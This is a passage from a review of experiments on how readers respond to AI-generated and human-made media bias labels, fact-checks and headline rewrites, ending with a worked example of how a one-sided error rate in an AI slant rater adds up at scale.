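Findings about labels that say an AI wrote a story do not carry over to slant ratings that an AI gives. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income and told about half of them that ChatGPT had produced it. This notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale because readers doubted the author. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites earlier research that traced such doubts to readers' assumption that an AI had written the whole text without supervision.

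There is little direct evidence on whether readers treat a slant rating differently because a machine made it. Bruchmann and colleagues used slant labels made by software in their experiments, but had no human-made labels to compare them with. Most other experiments tested related judgements, such as whether a story's wording is loaded or its claims are true.

### Markings from experts and from a classifier

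Spinde, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the closest comparison of human and machine judgements in *Enhancing media literacy*. They tested whether marked examples could teach people to notice biased wording on their own. They define bias as loaded word choice, so the marks show that a sentence favours a side, but not which one.

In the first of two experiments, in November 2021, the researchers recruited 512 people in the United States and Britain and kept 470 for the analysis. After a short introduction to media bias, everyone read 23 sentences from American news outlets. One group saw yellow highlighting on the sentences that a panel of five trained experts had judged biased. A second group saw it on the sentences classified as biased by a version of RoBERTa trained on the experts' judgements. The control group saw no highlighting. Everyone then read 23 new sentences without highlighting.

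Participants rated how far they agreed that each sentence was biased, using a six-point scale. The researchers converted the ratings to "biased" or "not biased" and used F1 to score each person against the experts' labels.

The table gives the differences between groups as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At a d of 0.42, an average member of the higher-scoring group would outscore about 66 per cent of the other group, and at 0.23, about 59 per cent.

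| Comparison | Both stages together | With markings visible | Afterwards, on unmarked sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human markings against none | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| AI markings against none | 0.23 | Not reported | 0.21 |
| Human markings against AI markings | Not reported | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Spinde and colleagues lead with the first column and conclude that human labels are more effective. But most of that advantage arose while the markings were visible, when the comparison favoured human labels because the experts' labels were the answer key. People shown the experts' labels could score well just by agreeing with the highlighting, while people shown the classifier's labels lost points if they trusted the classifier where it differed from the experts.

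The last column is a better test of learning, and the two kinds of marking had almost the same results there. Compared with the control group, the gain from human markings was statistically significant (p = 0.02), while the gain from AI markings narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.08). The AI markings probably taught people about as much as the human ones, but the evidence that they taught anything is weaker. The control group also improved by 0.21 between the two stages, presumably because rating 23 sentences is itself practice.

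The classifier made a lot of mistakes, although the paper is unclear about how many. It reports an F1 of 0.733 on the 23 teaching sentences, with 5 biased sentences missed and 8 neutral ones wrongly marked as biased. Only about half of the sentences were biased, so 13 errors in 23 would give an F1 of about 0.5. The same errors across the full set of 46 sentences would give 0.735, close to the reported figure. If the counts refer to the full set, the classifier was wrong on 28 per cent of the sentences. Readers still learned something from it.

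The expert ratings used to score readers were also not very reliable. The experts' agreement was 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, higher than in earlier datasets of this kind but far from full agreement. A reader's score therefore measures how closely the reader matched a panel whose members often disagreed.

The experiment provides little evidence about trust in AI, because the two sets of markings looked the same and the paper does not mention telling readers who had made them. It compares the quality of the markings, and readers could respond differently to an app that advertises its ratings as AI-made. The only hint of how they would respond is the survey about the Media Bias Detector, in which people's trust barely changed when they learned that AI had produced the labels.

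### Learning to spot bias in a whole article

The second experiment used full articles rather than sentences and compared kinds of marking instead of human and AI sources. In January 2022, 846 Americans practised on articles with different combinations of three aids. The first highlighted biased sentences, and some versions let readers click for a neutral rewording. The second underlined biased phrases. The third marked "politicized" phrases, which are typical of left-wing or right-wing writing, and showed which side each belonged to. Two human raters had chosen the biased sentences and phrases, while the politicized phrases came from an earlier computational analysis.

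Participants practised by choosing the more biased of two articles about the trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, an American teenager who had shot three people during street unrest. They then read an unmarked article about the launch of the James Webb space telescope and clicked on the parts they thought were biased.

Underlining the biased phrases in the practice articles helped most. It accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's scores on the telescope article, and it helped whether or not sentences were also highlighted. Highlighting sentences raised scores by about half a standard deviation when it was the only aid to spotting bias, but added nothing when the phrases were also underlined.

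Only the politicized phrases pointed to a political side, so they are the part of the experiment closest to a slant label. While visible, the phrases helped people choose the more biased article, with 71 per cent correct compared with 63 per cent without them. People who had practised with the phrases did slightly worse on the unmarked article. Spinde and colleagues suggest that the labels reminded readers of their own politics.

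That effect was small, about half a per cent of the variation in scores, and only just significant. The choice of test article may also have produced it, since someone trained to look for partisan phrases will find few in a report on a telescope. The researchers picked a neutral topic to keep readers' politics out of the test, so the result can't show whether the training would help with a story about abortion or guns. Even so, they counted about 9 per cent of the telescope article's words as biased, nearly as high a share as in some of the original stories about Rittenhouse, so loaded wording is clearly not the same as political slant.

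More conservative participants were less accurate in this experiment, and highlighted sentences helped them less. They may notice less loaded wording, or they may disagree with the annotators about which words are loaded, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Both experiments tested people minutes after they had practised, so it is unknown whether the skill lasts a week.

### An early test of AI advice

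The idea of an AI adviser for news readers is older than ChatGPT. In *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles*, Horne, Nevo and colleagues (2019) asked 654 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate articles for reliability and bias, each from 1 to 10. They defined a biased article as one-sided or opinionated, so these ratings, too, do not show whether an article leans left or right.

One group saw only the text. A second also saw a line in bold red type giving the AI's estimate, as a percentage, that the article was reliable or biased. A third saw the text, the estimate and an explanation that listed the four most important features behind the estimate, such as emotional tone, and highlighted examples in the article. The AI consisted of two classifiers that measured such features in the text.

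| Experts' verdict on the article | Readers rated | No AI | AI estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliability | 6.64 | 7.34 | 7.10 |
| Unreliable | Reliability | 5.01 | 4.79 | 3.84 |
| Biased | Bias | 6.58 | 6.97 | 7.15 |
| Unbiased | Bias | 4.37 | 4.42 | 3.89 |

The bare estimate improved ratings only for reliable articles. With an explanation, readers also marked unreliable articles down by 1.17 points (about half a standard deviation) and biased ones up by 0.57 (about a quarter of a standard deviation). The change for unbiased articles was too small to be sure of. Horne and colleagues point out that a program can highlight an emotional phrase but has nothing to highlight when an article is fair. A "Center" label would have the same problem.

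These gains are close to the best case, because the advice was always right. The researchers kept only articles on which all five raters agreed, and the classifiers put every one on the correct side. The experiment didn't test how readers respond to a persuasive explanation of a wrong rating, which matters more now than it did in 2019 because language models can write fluent reasons for any score.

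Some readers gained more than others. People who read news several times a day rated reliable articles 6.7 without help and 7.6 with it. People who never read news became less accurate with help, and their ratings of these articles fell from 6.4 to 5.6. Without help, people who often shared news on social media rated unreliable articles much too high, at 6.25, compared with 4.5 for people who never shared news. With an explanation, these ratings fell to 4.25 and 3.75. The frequent sharers were still less accurate, but they had improved the most on these articles. Some of these groups were probably small. Readers' own political leaning made little difference.

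### When the machine's verdict is wrong or vague

The evidence on bad advice comes from research on judgements of truth rather than slant. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which people saw political headlines with fact-checks from ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't significantly improve readers' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by people did.

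ChatGPT's mistakes explain part of this. When it called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. When it was unsure about a false headline, people believed it more. Suppose readers believe 60 per cent of true headlines and 40 per cent of false ones. If correct verdicts lower belief in the false headlines to 35 per cent and wrong ones lower belief in the true headlines to 55 per cent, readers are more sceptical overall but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

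The one benefit was that people were more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled correctly. DeVerna cautions, in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines study finds*, that the version of ChatGPT was already outdated and that participants saw a single response and could not question it. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but readers' reactions to each kind of mistake may not have changed.

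The result for unsure verdicts could matter for slant ratings, although the experiment did not test them. A model prone to centre collapse sometimes labels a story "Center" because it can't place it. Readers who take that label as an endorsement would be making the same error as those who believed a false headline because ChatGPT hadn't labelled it false.

In an experiment that also tested Ground News's slant labels, Hoq and colleagues showed readers ChatGPT's verdicts on the accuracy of headlines, not their slant. ChatGPT rated each headline accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate. Readers' own accuracy ratings closely followed these verdicts across the political spectrum. The numbers of likes, shares and comments beside a headline had no measurable effect.

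The paper's title ranks AI above institutions as an influence on readers, which the design can't establish. On average, Ground News's labels raised accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's verdicts did. That average understates ChatGPT's influence, because its verdicts raised the ratings of some headlines and lowered those of others. But Ground News's labels judged slant and ChatGPT's verdicts judged accuracy, so it isn't surprising that people asked about accuracy paid more attention to ChatGPT's. A fair test of the source's effect would attribute the same verdict to a human fact-checker and to ChatGPT.

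Readers' politics still affected what they would share when the verdict was vague. When a headline was rated "somewhat accurate", people were nearly twice as willing to share it if it came from their own side rather than the other.

### AI advice and the reader's own politics

A laboratory experiment in Rome suggests that AI advice can make partisan errors worse. In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi paid 76 participants to judge whether short news items were true, not whether they were slanted. Each person judged 30 items in three rounds of ten. People had written all the items in the first round. In the second, an AI had written the false ones, though participants didn't know this. In the third, participants saw an estimate from Grok, an AI model, of the probability that each item was true.

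The estimates did not improve participants' accuracy, which was 82 per cent in the first round, 84 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in the third. They believed false stories about as often as before, but the share of decisions in which they rejected a true story rose from 8.3 to 12.3 per cent between the second and third rounds, a change of borderline statistical significance.

The errors also followed people's opinions more closely. Manghi had asked for views on four issues, including immigration and the economy, and coded which side each item would support if it were true. In the first round, people strongly opposed to immigration were about 6 percentage points more likely than people with neutral views to misjudge a true story favourable to it. In the third round, with the AI's estimate on the screen, the gap was about 15 points. Participants seem to have become warier once AI was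 visible, mostly towards news they disliked. They also tended to disregard estimates near 50 per cent, whichever side the story favoured.

The sample is small, and everyone did the rounds in the same order, with different stories in each round, so fatigue or harder items could explain some of the change. The result held when Manghi adjusted for topic, truth and the order of items. If it is right, partisans, who already tend to see neutral coverage as hostile, may apply the same selective suspicion to a machine that rates it neutral.

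### Rewriting the headline instead of labelling it

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ten opinion headlines and their one-line summaries from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC to remove loaded language. They chose the ten that conservatives had trusted least in a pilot survey. Readers then rated a random mix of originals and rewrites on seven-point scales for trustworthiness, completeness, and how open they were to the writer's perspective.

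In the first experiment, the model could only swap emotive words for milder ones. In "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", it replaced "attack" with "criticism" and "license" with "permission". The 176 conservative readers each saw only one version, and they did not trust the milder headlines any more than the originals (a difference of 0.05 points, well within chance). Other conservatives, who saw both versions side by side, rated the milder ones slightly less biased (59 against 63 out of 100).

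In the second experiment, the model could rewrite the whole sentence, and the same order became one "viewed as permitting discrimination". Trust rose by 0.37 points among conservatives and by 0.16 among liberals, so toning down the headlines did not reduce trust on MSNBC's own side. The gain among conservatives is about as large as the one Bruchmann and colleagues got by labelling left-leaning articles "center", though the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different texts and questions.

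Rewriting has drawbacks that labelling does not. The phrase "viewed as" turns the columnist's own accusation into the opinion of unnamed observers, so the headline misreports the column. When conservative raters compared the originals with the recast versions, they judged that a factual claim had changed in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent for the word swaps. The instructions also asked the model to match "a conservative communication style", which is closer to tailoring a text for an audience than to making it neutral. Readers who see only the rewritten headline can't tell what the model took out, whereas they can check a label against the story.

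Feroz and Kunst also tested whether AI could predict these reactions. They gave o3-mini each participant's age, sex, race and attitudes and had it answer as that person. The simulated conservatives trusted the word-swapped headlines 0.27 points more than the originals. Real conservatives showed no such effect, and five other models made the same mistake. For the recast headlines, o3-mini got the direction right but predicted a gain of 0.54 among conservatives instead of 0.37. Three of the six models also predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur. A publisher that tested a new label on simulated readers could easily conclude that it worked when it had no effect.

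### What a one-sided error rate does at scale

The experiments measure how one label affects one reader, but an AI rater can label thousands of stories a day. Suppose a news app processes 10,000 stories daily, of which 3,000 lean left, 4,000 are centrist and 3,000 lean right. Its model mislabels 10 per cent of them, a much lower error rate than any model achieved on the AllSides articles. Suppose also that it labels 15 per cent of the left-leaning stories centrist, but only 5 per cent of the right-leaning ones.

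| Actual slant | Labelled left | Labelled centre | Labelled right | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (3,000) | 2,550 | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Centre (4,000) | 200 | 3,600 | 200 | 400 |
| Right (3,000) | 0 | 150 | 2,850 | 150 |
| All (10,000) | 2,750 | 4,200 | 3,050 | 1,000 |

Each day, the app would label 300 more stories right-leaning than left-leaning, although the real numbers are equal. It would also label 450 left-leaning stories "center", compared with 150 right-leaning ones. If that label makes a story more credible, as it did for left-leaning articles in one of Bruchmann's experiments, more left-leaning stories would benefit.

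A model that missed 10 per cent of the stories on each side would have the same overall accuracy, but its totals for left and right would match. An accuracy of 90 per cent therefore can't distinguish the two models. Dutta and colleagues' data hinted at a tilt in the same direction as this example for GPT-4o, which detected attacks on Democrats more reliably than attacks on Republicans.

Human raters can be one-sided too, but a panel that rated 50 stories a day at the same error rate would mislabel about five. A model repeats its mistake on every similar story, in every app that uses it.

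A small check would probably miss this difference in error rates. The Media Bias Detector's team had reviewers check 50 articles, including 20 from the left and 20 from the right. At the error rates in the table, a check of that size would find an average of three mistakes among the left stories and one among the right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers would need about 140 stories from each side to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.
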